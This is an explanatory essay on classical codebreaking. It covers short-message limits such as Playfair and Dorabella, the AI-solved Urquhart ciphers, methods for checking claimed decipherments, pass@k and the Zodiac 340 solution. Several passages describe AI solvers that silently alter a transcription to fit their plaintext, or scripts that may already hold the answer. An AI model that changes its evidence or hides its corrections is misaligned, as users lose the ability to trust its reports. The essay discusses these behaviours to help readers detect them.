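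The best test of short messages comes from the Playfair cipher, which replaces letters two at a time using a five-by-five square. In 1977 Cipher Deavours estimated its unicity distance in English as 22.69 letters. The German codebreaking blogger Klaus Schmeh later set a series of ever shorter challenges, and by the end of 2019 solvers had read the messages of 50, 40, 30, 28 and 26 letters. Bean and Helm, in *New records for Playfair solutions* (2025), worked on the remaining two, of 24 and 22 letters.

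They had no trouble finding readings. After their program had divided its output into words in every possible way, they had about 4 billion candidates for the longer message and 1.8 billion for the shorter. Most were ungrammatical, but "we are creating a bold pilot" and "would everyone care for it" are perfectly good English. They ranked the candidates with several statistical models of the language, some built on short sequences of letters and others on sequences of words. This is how the true plaintexts fared:

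| Model | 26 letters | 24 letters | 22 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of six or more letters | 1st | Below 50,000th | Below 50,000th |
| Word sequences from 200,000 books | 1st | Not in the top million | In the top 10,000 |
| Word sequences from billions of web pages | 1st | In the top 2,000 | In the top 5,000 |

Only one of these failures was an accident, in which the program split BELOW into BE LOW. Bean and Helm finished only because Schmeh, who had the answers, told them how high the true texts ranked on their lists. They then went through the top candidates by hand and picked out FIND DEAD DROPS BELOW BRIDGE and MONEY IS HIDDEN BEHIND HUT. The first had appeared exactly once in more than a year of trying different scoring methods, with a score of 503 against a cutoff of 500.

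The 24-letter message is longer than Deavours's estimate, yet Bean and Helm could not have identified its plaintext from the ciphertext alone. They blame the missing articles, and think that "Find the dead drops below the bridge" would have scored very highly. Omitting articles has the same effect as omitting vowels. The 26-letter message, WAIT FOR FURTHER INSTRUCTIONS, came first because it is a stock phrase, and its wording probably helped its solvers more than its length did. Two extra letters should eliminate all but about one in 84 of the competing readings, which would move a text from 2,000th place to about 24th.

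### How far past the unicity distance is far enough

At the unicity distance, a solver should expect about one spurious key, so a message of exactly that length is too short to rely on. For simple substitution, the expected number at 28 letters is 0.43. If spurious keys are scattered at random among messages, about a third of messages of that length have at least one. Shannon advised trusting a solution when the message is "considerably greater" in length than the unicity distance, and treating it as "highly suspicious" when the message is about as long as that distance or shorter. Ten letters beyond the distance is a large margin if the estimate of redundancy is right, but that estimate is usually the weakest part of the calculation.

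A message well over the minimum length still supports the reading as a whole better than it supports each word. The calculation treats every wrong key as producing an unrelated string, but a key with one wrong entry produces nearly the right text. If a sign appears only once, in a word that could be "hand" or "land", the other three hundred letters may not show which is correct.

No margin of extra length can prove that a particular reading is correct. The formula gives the number of accidental readings to expect across many messages, and it assumes that the true method is among those the solver has counted.

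### Enough letters and still no reading: Dorabella

In 1897 the English composer Edward Elgar sent an acquaintance, Dora Penny, a note of 87 signs. Each sign is one, two or three semicircles facing one of eight directions. The popular guess is that the note is English in a simple substitution cipher. If so, it is three times as long as it needs to be for only one reading to fit, and a good solver ought to find that reading quickly.

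Hauer, Choi and colleagues, in *Experimental Analysis of the Dorabella Cipher with Statistical Language Models* (2021), first tested their solvers on 300 ciphers of 87 letters, made from Jane Austen's correspondence. The best program recovered 88 percent of the letters on average. Its best attempt at Dorabella begins "ychswamsopledieveeacce", and the other programs did no better. They concluded that Elgar probably did not use simple substitution in English. Wase (2023), in *Dorabella unMASCed*, reached the same conclusion for both English and Latin. The inference is sound for ordinary prose, because the tests show that the programs usually succeed at this length. But if Elgar wrote in private abbreviations, tests on Austen's prose would be a poor guide to how the programs would do on his message.

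People who give up the simple method tend to allow more choices than 87 signs can settle. In 1970 Eric Sams proposed a reading with partly phonetic spelling, in which a sign did not always have the same value. Hauer and colleagues call it neither verifiable nor falsifiable. To see why such a reading is hard to test, suppose that each sign could take any of three values. That adds 138 bits to the 88 of the scrambled alphabet, for a total of 226. If phonetic spelling lowered the redundancy to 2 bits per letter, the whole message would supply only 174, and an enormous number of sensible readings would fit.

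There may also be no message. In *Artificial neural network for hoax cryptogram identification* (2024), Foxon trained a small neural network on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and 10,000 strings of random letters, all 87 letters long. Using 15 statistics, such as the number of different letters and how evenly they occur, the network sorted 99.8 percent of the texts correctly. It gave Dorabella a 0.9996 probability of being English. This doesn't rule out a hoax, because the only alternative was a string in which all 26 letters are equally likely, and few people inventing a hoax would produce that.

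Foxon's *Machine learning for text classification in classical cryptography* (2025) added two other kinds of gibberish. One had letters in random order with the frequencies of English, and the other resembled random typing on a typewriter. The probability of English fell to 0.75 with one model and 0.81 with another, and Foxon advises caution even about those figures. They still do not account for any other cipher Elgar might have used.

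Foxon's own statistics may explain why Dorabella looks like English but resists solution. Single signs repeat about as unevenly as English letters do, but groups of three, which solving programs depend on, hardly repeat. Of the 85 groups, 83 are different, compared with an average of 78.5 in the English passages and 84.8 in the random strings. Hauer and colleagues also found that in 13 pairs of neighboring signs, the two signs are mirror images. Only 123 of 100,000 simulated ciphers had that many. Keith Massey, who had pointed out the pairs in a video, took them as an indication that the note was a joke, while Hauer and colleagues suggest that they might stand for something like double letters. In either case, simple substitution would be the wrong method.

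### Two readings on purpose

A solver who breaks a running key cipher recovers two sensible texts and has to decide which was the message. In Vigenère's cipher with a double meaning, both texts are messages. Tomokiyo explains the mechanism, as he understands it, in Cryptiana's *Vigenere's Cipher That Allows Two Readings* (2026). The writer combines the first plaintext with a second plaintext in place of a key text. The recipient has no key text to subtract, so each cell of the square table has to contain two ciphertext letters instead of one, which together identify one letter from each plaintext.

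Tomokiyo is interested in a cipher whose user could disclose one text and withhold the other. He doubts that it would give much protection against a tyrannical government, and an interrogator who knew the method would certainly ask for the second text. A codebreaker who did not know the method could more easily go wrong. If they read only the first message, they would find that each of its letters had up to 26 two-letter signs, and would naturally take these for homophones. Their reading would make sense, and with enough ciphertext Shannon's calculation would correctly rule out chance as the explanation, but the second message would still be hidden in what looked like the writer's free choice among the homophones.

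## Checking a claimed reading step by step

Shannon's calculation can show that a message is long enough to have only one sensible reading. It cannot show that a particular reading follows from the ciphertext. An agent may have miscounted, misread a sign, or bent its rule wherever the result looked wrong. Seven steps will catch most such faults, and the cheapest come first:

1. State the rule so that a stranger could apply it.
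2. Regenerate the plaintext from the ciphertext and the key with newly written code.
3. List every exception and work out what it costs.
4. Test the key on text that played no part in finding it.
5. Compare the result with what scrambled ciphertexts give.
6. Inspect the original document.
7. Have someone else repeat the work.

Sir Thomas Urquhart's two ciphers are good examples. Claude Fable 5.1 solved both, and Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published the results in August 2026. The short cipher passes nearly every test easily, while the long one has many irregularities.

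### A rule that a stranger can apply

In the short cipher, the Cyphral Distich, the number in position *i* of either line gives the position of a word in the *i*-th of the 32 numbered paragraphs, counting from the start of that paragraph. The first letter of that word is the decoded letter. The first line starts with 5, 3, 27 and 38. The fifth word of the first paragraph begins with O, the third word of the second with G, the 27th word of the third with O, and the 38th word of the fourth with D. The whole first line decodes to O GOD UPHOLD KING CHARLS THE SECOND AND, and the second to MAKE HIM THE SUPREME RULER OF THIS LAND.

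The rule also explains why earlier solvers failed. According to Jaff, they tried frequency analysis and various kinds of substitution, which assume that a number keeps its meaning throughout. But under the rule, the five 3s in the first line stand for G, R, E, O and A.

A stranger would still need to know that one position comes out right only if the Latin phrase "hinc inde" counts as a single word. They would also need to know which text to count in. Jaff's agent used an 1834 edition.

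Fable 5.1 then tried the same idea on the Cyphral Octastich in Urquhart's book *The Jewel* (1652). This cipher has 285 numbers, for an eight-line poem and a closing line of ten letters. The *k*-th number counts words on page *k* of the book, except that from position 159 onward it counts words on page *k* − 1. The plaintext is another royalist prayer, which opens with GREAT LORD, MANTAINE THAT REGAL FAMILIE and closes with AMEN, SO BE IT. The rule needs some shift like this because *The Jewel* has only 284 numbered pages, so the last number would otherwise have no page. But the page count doesn't determine where the shift should start, and the agent presumably chose 159 because the letters then read as English.

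Richard Shapiro, in the *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology*, gives an example of how much a claimed reading depends on a fixed rule for choosing letters. A sixteenth-century French dialogue on love appeared under the name Battista Fregoso, but the first letters of the lines in a fourteen-line poem at the front spell THOMAS SEBILLET. If a searcher would have checked only the first or last letters of the lines in five prefatory poems, there are ten places to look, and a poet's name is very unlikely to appear in any of them by accident. If the searcher could instead choose any of ten positions separately for each of the fourteen lines, there would be 10¹⁴ possibilities, and Shapiro would reject the claim.

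### New code, and the agent's own script

A program given only the numbers and the book should be able to reproduce the proposed plaintext. Fable 5.1 wrote such a program for the Octastich. For each of the 285 positions, it prints the page, the word, the letter, and how far off the number is.

A script written by the solving agent is useful because it defines the rule more exactly than prose does and catches counting errors. But it is weak evidence that the reading is right, because it will contain any misunderstanding the agent had. If the agent divided the book into pages wrongly, the script will divide it the same way. The script may even contain the answer, as corrections the agent typed in one by one or, at worst, as the poem itself.

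A checker can test fairly quickly whether the code deciphers the text or already contains the plaintext. Changing one number in the input should change only one letter of the output, and searching the code for fragments of the plaintext should find nothing. The checker can also switch off every correction and see how much of the text is still correct. For the Octastich, that should be at least 231 of the 275 letters that the agent could read.

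A program that someone writes from the one-sentence rule, without looking at the agent's script, is better evidence. A second agent can write this program, although another copy of the same model may well treat hyphenated words the same way. The Distich can be checked without a program. Its 64 numbers add up to 1,073, and the largest is 70, so one person with the book could count every word by hand in an hour or so.

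For some ciphers, it is easier to check a reading in the other direction, from plaintext to ciphertext. In April 1542 Cardinal Alessandro Farnese sent a letter partly in cipher to the Pope's ambassador at the Emperor's court in Spain. *The Farnese letter* (Klee, 2026) presents a recovered key that gives each plaintext letter a code of one or two digits. The code for D is 73, but 7 and 3 are also the codes for N and M, so even with the right key a program has to guess where one code ends and the next begins. Enciphering requires no such guess. "Dopo la" ("after the") becomes 73 4 57 4 03 5, and the cipher begins with those digits, except for a null (a meaningless digit), 9, between the two words. A program that enciphers the whole proposed text and lists the differences will show every null and misspelling that the reading depends on.

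The Octastich also allows this, because Urquhart almost always chose the first word on the page that began with the letter he needed. Someone with the poem and the book but not the cipher could therefore predict 231 of the numbers exactly.

The Distich is less regular. Its two lines share the same 32 paragraphs, and in four of these both lines need the same letter: R in the 18th, and A, N and D in the last three, because "and" rhymes with "land". The two numbers for each letter would be equal if Urquhart had always taken the first suitable word, but they are 3 and 33 for R, 3 and 11 for A, 16 and 32 for N, and 6 and 42 for D. The second line has the later word every time, so he may have avoided using a word twice.

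### What the exceptions cost

Jaff's post includes the agent's own, unusually frank list of exceptions in the Octastich. Of the 275 readable positions, 231 are exact and 44 are off by one to three words. The agent blames these offsets on hyphenated words, ampersands, paragraph numbers and a Greek phrase missing from the digital text. It could not read nine letters in the fifth line, which come out as CONERTHTO. IRISH appears as IRSH. The list leaves one position unexplained, since taking the nine unread letters from 285 leaves 276, not 275.

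Each exception is a choice that could help to turn a wrong text into a sensible one. The main ones cost about this much:

| Choice | Bits |
|---|---|
| Which 44 of the 275 positions are off | 170 |
| How far each is off, and in which direction (six possibilities) | 114 |
| Where the page shift begins | 8 |
| Total | About 290 |

At 3.2 bits per letter, 275 letters of English have about 880 bits of redundancy, three times the total. Seventeenth-century spelling makes 880 an overestimate, but even at 2 bits per letter there would be 550. The solver also chose which stretch to leave unread and may have discarded other rules. Allowing 12 bits for the stretch and 20 for a million discarded rules raises the total to about 325 bits, still well below 550.

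The sum works out only because 231 positions need no adjustment. If the agent had allowed itself to move any number by up to three words and had kept no list, every position would have offered a choice of seven words. That is 2.8 bits per position, or 772 bits over the whole poem, which is uncomfortably close to 880 and far more than 550. A user who asks an agent for a reading "allowing for small counting errors" may be giving it this much freedom without realizing it.

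Exceptions weaken a claimed reading less if the checker can predict them. For example, a checker who decides beforehand to count hyphenated compounds as one word no longer has to treat the positions affected as exceptions. The convention has to apply on every page, including those where it makes the result worse.

The agent tried to get English from CONERTHTO by dropping letters, assuming misprinted numbers and shifting pages, but failed. An anonymous reader of Schneier's blog proposed AND CONERTH TO, with Conerth as a variant of a family name. Another repair is to drop the C, change the N to V and change the second T to R, which gives OVERTHRO. The phrase "and overthro this usurp'd authoritie" fits what a royalist would have prayed for in 1652. But choosing one letter to drop and two to change takes about 17 bits, and eight letters of English supply between 16 and 26, so the ciphertext barely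 supports the repair. An editor of the poem should print CONERTHTO and put the guesses in a note.

The same kind of counting can sometimes justify a very short reading. In an early copy of Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, someone wrote "YB: YRFGRE" in the margin near the first mention of the Redcross knight. A shift of twelve places in the 24-letter Elizabethan alphabet turns this into "LO: LESTER", or Lord Leicester. Shapiro assumes that about 10,000 of the 110 billion possible eight-letter strings would have made sense. With 24 shifts to try, the chance that any of them would make sense by accident is about 1 in 458,000. If the solver would also have tried a hundred other equally small families of ciphers, the chance rises to about 1 in 4,600, which is still small.

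Shapiro counts every text that would have passed for a solution, and he finds that people with dubious claims never do. For example, those who find the name WRIOTHESLEY in Shakespeare's *Sonnets* calculate the chance of finding that name but leave out the other names they would have been just as pleased to find.

### Text that played no part in finding the key

A solver chooses a key because it makes sense of part of the message, so that part reads well partly because of how the key was chosen. The rest of the message is a fairer test. The Distich rule has no adjustable values apart from the treatment of "hinc inde". If the agent first believed the rule when it saw O GOD, the other 60 letters were a test of it.

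In the Octastich, the agent could adjust the page shift. It needed only a few letters after position 158 to set the shift, and the last three lines of the poem and the Amen then decoded cleanly. They contain 108 letters, over which the agent had no freedom except for the small slips in counting. The Octastich as a whole also supports the method of the Distich, though less strongly than if the agent had not replaced paragraphs with pages in the rule.

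For a long letter in simple substitution or a diplomatic code, a user can arrange such a test in advance by withholding the last third from the agent, then decrypting it with the key from the first two thirds. Signs that occur only in the withheld part will stay blank, but the rest should read as continuous prose if the key is correct. The first two thirds must be long enough to solve, so the test doesn't work for a message of thirty letters.

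The solver's tools need to be checked with the same care. Klee's search program scored possible readings with a statistical model of Italian, trained on about 4.9 million letters of text. Most came from Machiavelli, Castiglione and Vasari, and about 720,000 came from an edition of reports by papal ambassadors. Klee points out that this edition does not print the Farnese letter. If it did, the model might have steered the search towards a plaintext that was in its own training text. Users of a general-purpose model usually cannot rule that out, because they do not know what was in the training data.

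Klee also removed every H from the training text and reduced double letters to single ones, guessing that the clerk spelled this way. He says the guess matched, since the key has no code for H and the letter contains spellings such as "tute". His method partly guaranteed the match, because a program that has never seen an H cannot propose a code for it. But if the clerk had used a code for H, the program would have had to assign it to another letter, and the resulting errors should have been visible in the text.

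### Comparing with scrambled ciphertexts

A permutation test measures how surprising a pattern is. The analyst shuffles the ciphertext thousands of times and counts how often the pattern is at least as strong as in the original. Shuffling keeps the same letters but changes their order, so if shuffled versions rarely show the pattern, it probably depends on the order of the letters.

In *Cryptodiagnosis of "Kryptos K4"*, Bean ran several tests of this kind on the 97 letters of K4. In rows of 21, the letters formed 76 vertical pairs, with 11 repeats. Only about one in 6,750 shuffles of the letters had as many. Passages from the King James Bible, written out the same way, averaged 9.7 repeats, so the pattern might be a trace of the plaintext that survived encipherment.

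But enthusiasts had noticed the repeats at width 21 before anyone tested them. If repeats at any width from 2 to 48 would have struck them equally, the chance of finding such a pattern somewhere rises to about 1 in 144. If ten other kinds of pattern would also have struck them, the chance exceeds 1 in 15. Bean quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who called choosing a test after seeing the data "dangerous, useful, and often done". According to Good, cryptanalysts called a very far-fetched hypothesis of this sort a "kinkus", and found it hard to judge afterwards how likely one had been in the first place.

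Bean's other results have the same weakness. Where the plaintext letter occurs in the word KRYPTOS, the known ciphertext letter tends to be unusually close to it in the alphabet. About one shuffle in 5,520 produced this result. Two other tests compared the different ciphertext letters that stand for the same plaintext letter, and gave about 1 in 240 and 1 in 310. Multiplying these figures together would be wrong, because all three tests use the same 24 known letters and the last two measure nearly the same thing.

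Such patterns can still be worth investigating. The Zodiac killer's 340-sign message had an unusual number of repeated pairs at width 19, and the solution showed that the enciphering method had caused them. For K4, one possible cause was a variant of the Playfair cipher that enciphers vertical pairs. Shuffling could not have ruled this out, but the plaintext word BERLIN, which Sanborn released as a clue in 2010, did, because two different plaintext pairs would have had to produce the same ciphertext pair, ZT.

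To test a reading and not just a pattern, the checker shuffles the ciphertext and repeats what the solver did. For Urquhart's ciphers, that means applying the fixed rule to shuffled numbers. If the solver fitted a key, the checker has to fit a new one to each shuffled version. Reusing the original key would make the reading look better than it should, because that key was fitted to the original ciphertext and will do worse on any other.

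The agent's evidence from the Octastich, 231 exact hits on first occurrences, needs a comparison like this because random numbers would also often land on the first word on a page with a given initial. The first word on a page is always the first with its initial. With the initials of ordinary modern English, the tenth word is the first with its initial about 55 percent of the time, and the fiftieth about 11 percent. Many of Urquhart's numbers should be small, because words with common initials turn up early on a page. If someone shuffled his numbers among the pages, about 45 percent of them, or about 125 out of 275, would probably still land on first occurrences.

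The actual figure of 231 is so much higher that practically no shuffle would reach it. The 45 percent is an estimate, which anyone with the numbers and the digital text could replace with a count from 10,000 shuffles. The test doesn't depend on the poem, so it would show that the numbers belong to those pages even if the plaintext were in a language nobody could read.

In CONERTHTO, eight of the nine letters are exact first occurrences. Nine random numbers would produce at least eight only about once in a hundred tries, so Urquhart probably looked up those letters on those pages. Misprinted numbers are therefore a poor explanation, and the result counts against OVERTHRO unless Urquhart made the slips himself.

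### Looking at the original

An 1834 reprint cannot show that Urquhart published the Distich in 1653. Almost everything known about the early copies comes from comments that KC and Robinson (2026) and other readers left under Schneier's post, and from a news item by one of those readers. The most active of these readers signs as kjfriedo and told Klaus Schmeh about the Distich in 2014 under another pseudonym.

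The British Library's copy of the 1653 book does lack the Distich, kjfriedo reports in *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém*, a Slovak item on the Czech website Root.cz. The database Early English Books Online, where many researchers would look first, has the same copy. But kjfriedo reports that a copy in the National Library of Scotland (shelfmark H.32.a.39) contains the whole cipher, and cites photographs in a book by D. P. J. A. Scheers. Tomokiyo wrote about that book in a March 2021 post on Cryptiana, so the book was already out five years before the AI solution.

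The catalogue entry for a third copy, in New Zealand, mentions a "differently set final gathering". A gathering is a group of leaves that the binder folds and sews together. If the printer set the end of the book twice, that could explain why only some copies have the cipher. kjfriedo thinks someone needs to compare the physical copies before deciding which version came first. If the report about the Scottish copy is right, the gap in the British Library's copy is not evidence against the cipher.

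The worry with the Octastich was different: a faulty digital text might have produced the oddities. kjfriedo obtained scans of a 1652 copy of *The Jewel* in Glasgow and counted words on the difficult pages. Pages 149 to 157 again gave CONERTHTO, and page 158 gave the T of THIS. With the page shift, the next three numbers gave H, I and S, although the H depends on how one counts a word broken across two lines. The page numbers run without a gap, so a missing or duplicated page in that copy does not explain the shift. These results are in the comment thread, with the warning that kjfriedo had not yet checked all 285 positions.

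With a manuscript, looking at the original mainly means checking the transcription. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* gives an idea of what can go wrong. Faced with enciphered postcards, GPT-4o made many mistakes, while GPT-5.2 did much better. These were some of GPT-5.2's results:

| Postcard | Transcription | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for letters, with 1 for A | A few mistakes in unclear places | Correct apart from small errors |
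| Pigpen, in which pieces of a grid stand for letters | Nearly correct after several hints | Only with the key, or after orders to search the web for one |
| Letters, digits and symbols mixed | Confused 4 with 7 and 3 with 9 | Five words |
| Plain text in stretched letters, upside down | Partly correct, but stated with very high confidence | No cipher to solve |

The model read the stretched writing correctly only after the researchers fed one of its own intermediate images back to it as a new input. Its confidence in the earlier, partly wrong reading was not a reliable sign of accuracy. The paper is a case study of single postcards and gives no error rates. Newer models are stronger, and GPT-6 Astra coped with a blurry scan of a much harder document, but the kinds of mistakes in the table are still the ones to look for.

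The numbered postcard shows a subtler problem. GPT-5.2 corrected most of its own transcription errors while deciphering, probably by inferring the intended words from context. The corrections were right here, but a model that does this is changing the ciphertext to fit the plaintext, and if the plaintext were wrong, the changes would hide it. A user should save the transcription before the solving starts and treat every later change as an exception. The researchers advise telling the model to count the signs in each line and list all the different signs, which makes changes easier to find. They also recommend supplying any plaintext the user already knows. This helps the model a great deal, but the user can no longer use those words to check the answer.

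Klee avoided most of this by starting from someone else's transcription, made in January 2016. That was more than ten years before the solution, so the transcriber could not have favored a key that nobody had found. The transcription marks 44 of the 6,577 digits as unreadable and records a dot or other mark above another 207. Klee ran the search on this version and afterwards compared the transcription with larger photographs. If the key had worked only after corrections to the digits, a reader could have seen that.

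### Repeating the work

Anyone repeating the work should start from the sources, not the solver's files. This is easy for the Distich because the National Library of Scotland has put online its scans of the 1834 edition, the *Works of Sir Thomas Urquhart*. The relevant paragraphs are on pages 412 to 417.

At least one person disputed the solution at once. The first comment under Schneier's post of 9 September links to a file on GitHub, in a folder whose name contains the words "distich-refutation" and the date 1 September, the day after Jaff's post. The commenter wrote only "Not sure what's going on here", and the readers who replied discussed the British Library copy and other matters, so the thread gives no reason to accept or reject the file's argument. To refute the decoding, the file would have to name positions where the rule produces a different letter, whereas a case against Urquhart's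 authorship would be about the copies.

The reports since then agree with Jaff on the decoding. kjfriedo obtained all 64 letters of the Distich from the 1834 text. On 7 November David Oranchak, who helped solve the Zodiac killer's 340-sign message, announced a video that goes through the steps of verifying both ciphers. He wrote that the solutions "do appear to be correct". Oranchak has no evident stake in the result and has seen many false solutions, so his is the best check either reading has had.

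He had traced the Distich only to the 1834 edition and the Octastich only to a 1983 edition, and he asked for help finding the originals. kjfriedo had named the Scottish and Glasgow copies in the same thread two months earlier. A librarian in Edinburgh could confirm one of those reports by opening a book, but until somebody does so publicly, the date of the Distich rests on a pseudonymous comment and a citation. The plaintext is much better supported, because anyone can repeat the count.

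### The letter to Marmont

Napoleon's stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, sent the letter in 1809 to Marshal Auguste de Marmont, who was on the eastern shore of the Adriatic, far from other French troops. Its two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters describe the positions of French and allied forces. Carter Church gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image, and had a reading six hours later.

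Church didn't believe the solution at first. In Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, he says it convinced him because it is "mechanically testable", with "essentially zero chance an incorrect key could produce coherent and historically consistent output". This is a sound argument against a key that is wrong throughout, provided the letter is long enough. A code with 300 entries needs a text of around 640 letters before only one reading fits. The letter has nearly a thousand signs if its lines average forty.

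The argument does not rule out wrong entries for signs that occur only once. In a report on troop positions, those signs are likely to stand for place names and unit sizes, which are what a historian most wants to know. A wrong entry can still give a sensible sentence, since "two battalions at Zara" makes as much sense as "three battalions at Ragusa".

Only part of the checking is "mechanically testable." Applying a key to a transcription takes no judgment, but someone who reads French has to decide whether the result is coherent, and someone who knows the campaign has to decide whether it fits the history. The agent may also have information about the campaign, so a fit with the history is an independent check only if the agent did not use that history to choose between possible place names.

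Church spent several evenings going over the result and then asked Tomokiyo to verify it, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times. This was the right thing to do, since Church had learned very little about codebreaking. AFP does not say what Tomokiyo tested. A reviewer can read the French and find it convincing, decrypt a few lines with the key, or make a new transcription from the scan and work through all of it. Only the last is likely to find a cipher symbol that the agent misread and then corrected without saying so. That check matters here because the same agent both transcribed and solved the cipher.

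To complete the check, Church could publish the transcription and the key, noting beside each entry how often its sign occurs. A historian would then know which names to trust. The best further test would be to try the key on another letter. If Eugène and Marmont exchanged others in the same cipher, most of them should be readable at once with the key, and signs that appear only once in the 1809 letter would appear again in new sentences.

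## What repeated attempts buy when a check exists

Anyone with the right book can check the solution to Urquhart's Distich in about an hour, yet in 373 years nobody seems to have found the rule before Jaff's agent did. Codebreaking is often like this, because a cipher's inventor wants it to be easy to read with the key and very hard without it. If a check rejects wrong readings with little effort and practically never accepts one, as with Paradigm's checker for K4, a user can tolerate hundreds of failures for the sake of one success.

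### The chance of at least one success

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt yields the correct reading. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, *k* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is called pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1 percent, 300 attempts all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent, so pass@300 is about 95 percent. The first hundred attempts give a 63 percent chance of a success, the second hundred add 23 percentage points, and the third hundred add only 8.5. For any small *p*, a 95 percent chance takes roughly 3/*p* attempts, which is 60 when *p* is 5 percent and 3,000 when it is 0.1 percent.

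*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which derives the same formula, notes that repetition helps most when *p* is neither tiny nor close to one. If *p* is one in 100,000, 300 attempts have only a 0.3 percent chance of success. If *p* is 90 percent, a second attempt raises the chance to 99 percent, leaving little to gain from more.

Nobody knows *p* in advance, so a user has to estimate it from a trial run. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, the obvious approach is to put *c*/*n* into the formula, but the result is too low on average. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) credits a better estimate to Chen and colleagues, who introduced pass@k in 2021 for testing models that write code:

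pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose that 2 of 10 attempts succeed and the user wants to estimate pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 56 of them include neither success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78 percent. The simple formula, with a success rate of 20 percent, gives 67 percent. The estimate of Chen and colleagues is unbiased, meaning that its average over many trial runs equals the true value.

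The pass@*k* estimator, which uses *n* trial attempts to estimate the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, works only for *k* up to *n*. If every trial attempt fails, the estimate is zero for every such *k*, even though *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, may be above zero. If *p* is 0.5 percent, 300 attempts would all fail about 22 percent of the time, but another thousand would almost certainly include at least one success.

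### Why the gains are slower in practice

The formula describes one puzzle with one value of *p*. For a collection of puzzles, pass@k is the average of the puzzles' separate pass@k values, so difficult puzzles lower it. If each of 100 ciphers had a *p* of 5 percent, 100 attempts at each would solve about 99 of them. If instead ten had a *p* of 45 percent, twenty had 2.5 percent, and seventy had zero, the average *p* would still be 5 percent, but ten attempts at each cipher would solve about 14, a hundred would solve about 28, and no number of attempts would solve more than 30.

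The easy puzzles are solved early, so later attempts go mostly to puzzles that the model rarely solves. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which the hardest cases account for most of the remaining failures. When many puzzles have a *p* (the chance of success per attempt) close to zero, the unsolved share tends to fall as a power of *k*, the number of attempts. If it falls as *k*^−0.3, halving it takes ten times as many attempts. By contrast, if every puzzle had a *p* of 1 percent, every 69 more attempts would halve the unsolved share.

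A historian with one letter to read does not know *p*, the chance that a single attempt will solve it. If the historian starts out thinking that *p* is equally likely to be 1 percent or zero, 300 failures should lower the probability that it is 1 percent to about 5 percent. Another 300 attempts would have about a 4 percent chance of success, so it would make more sense to change something, such as the transcription or the assumed language, than to continue.

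Differences in *p* also mean that the best model for a single attempt may be the wrong one for a large search. Suppose that one model always solves half of a set of ciphers and never solves the rest, while another has a 10 percent chance per attempt on 80 percent of them and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per cipher, the first model solves 50 percent of the set and the second solves 8 percent on average. With fifty attempts, the first still solves 50 percent, but the second solves about 80 percent. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training in which a program marks a model's answers can create a similar trade-off by raising pass@1 and lowering pass@256.

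### A million restarts

Codebreaking programs relied on repetition long before language models existed. Many begin with a random key, alter it in small steps, and keep the changes that make the output look more like real language. Such a program often gets stuck at a local optimum, a wrong key that no small change will improve. The usual remedy is a random restart, in which the program begins again with a different key.

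In *Decipherment with a Million Random Restarts*, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein (2013) tested the effect of running a million restarts, when ten to a hundred were common practice. In each restart, their program refined a random key through 200 rounds, using statistics on three-letter sequences. They kept the key with the highest score. Three consumer graphics cards completed the million restarts about a thousand times faster than an ordinary processor could have run them one at a time.

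The test material came from the Zodiac killer, who murdered at least five people in northern California in the late 1960s and mailed four ciphers. Donald and Bettye Harden solved the first, a homophonic cipher of 408 symbols, by hand within days.

On the Zodiac killer's 408-symbol cipher, which Donald and Bettye Harden had already solved by hand, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein's program recovered an average of 18 percent of the text correctly with one restart and 90 percent with a hundred. More restarts did not improve accuracy.

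They also built a harder cipher, with 340 signs and 63 different symbols, to resemble the killer's unsolved second one. Accuracy on this cipher rose by another nine percentage points between 100 and 100,000 restarts, because the program reached the best-scoring group of keys only about 90 times in a million. By the 3/*p* rule, a 95 percent chance of reaching it takes about 33,000 restarts. The keys the program found most often were worse. Where the plaintext had "beautiful", two common keys gave "ntyouldli" and "veautital", and the rare best one gave "veautiful".

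The score was a good but imperfect check. On the 408-sign cipher, the best-scoring key in a million restarts was 89 percent accurate. When the researchers started the program from the true key, it ended with a key that scored slightly lower but was 92 percent accurate. The scoring statistics also relied heavily on the killer's own writings. For the constructed cipher, the researchers removed the enciphered passage from those writings. They don't mention doing the same for the 408-sign cipher, so the 90 percent figure for that cipher may be inflated.

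A million restarts on the real 340-sign cipher produced nonsense. To interpret this failure, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein made 100 more ciphers of the same kind and ran 10,000 restarts on each. The program recovered more than 51 percent of the text in all but two, which is usually enough for a person to recognize a partial solution. They concluded, correctly, that the killer had probably not used a homophonic cipher written in the normal reading order. No number of restarts could have succeeded while the program read the signs in the wrong order.

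### The Zodiac killer's 340-sign cipher

In December 2020, David Oranchak, the Australian mathematician Sam Blake, and Jarl Van Eycke, who wrote the fast solving program AZdecrypt, solved the Zodiac Killer's 340-character cipher. Their 2024 paper, *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher*, describes how they searched over reading orders instead of repeating the same search for a key.

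1. Blake generated billions of ways to rearrange the 17-by-20 grid and kept those that produced many repeated pairs of signs. He and Oranchak extended the search to grids split into sections.
2. Early runs through the solving programs seemed to find nothing. Fearing that they had overlooked a success, the two men queued 655,088 arrangements for another run on 2 December. AZdecrypt now used statistics on six-letter sequences instead of five, and a new feature put spaces between the probable words.
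3. By the next day, with only a small part of the queue finished, one result contained HOPE YOU ARE, TRYING TO CATCH ME and THE GAS CHAMBER. The readable phrases made up 23 percent of the text, and the rest was gibberish.
4. Oranchak took the first nine rows and fixed those three phrases in place as cribs. They settled 27 of the 63 symbols, and the program quickly worked out the rest.
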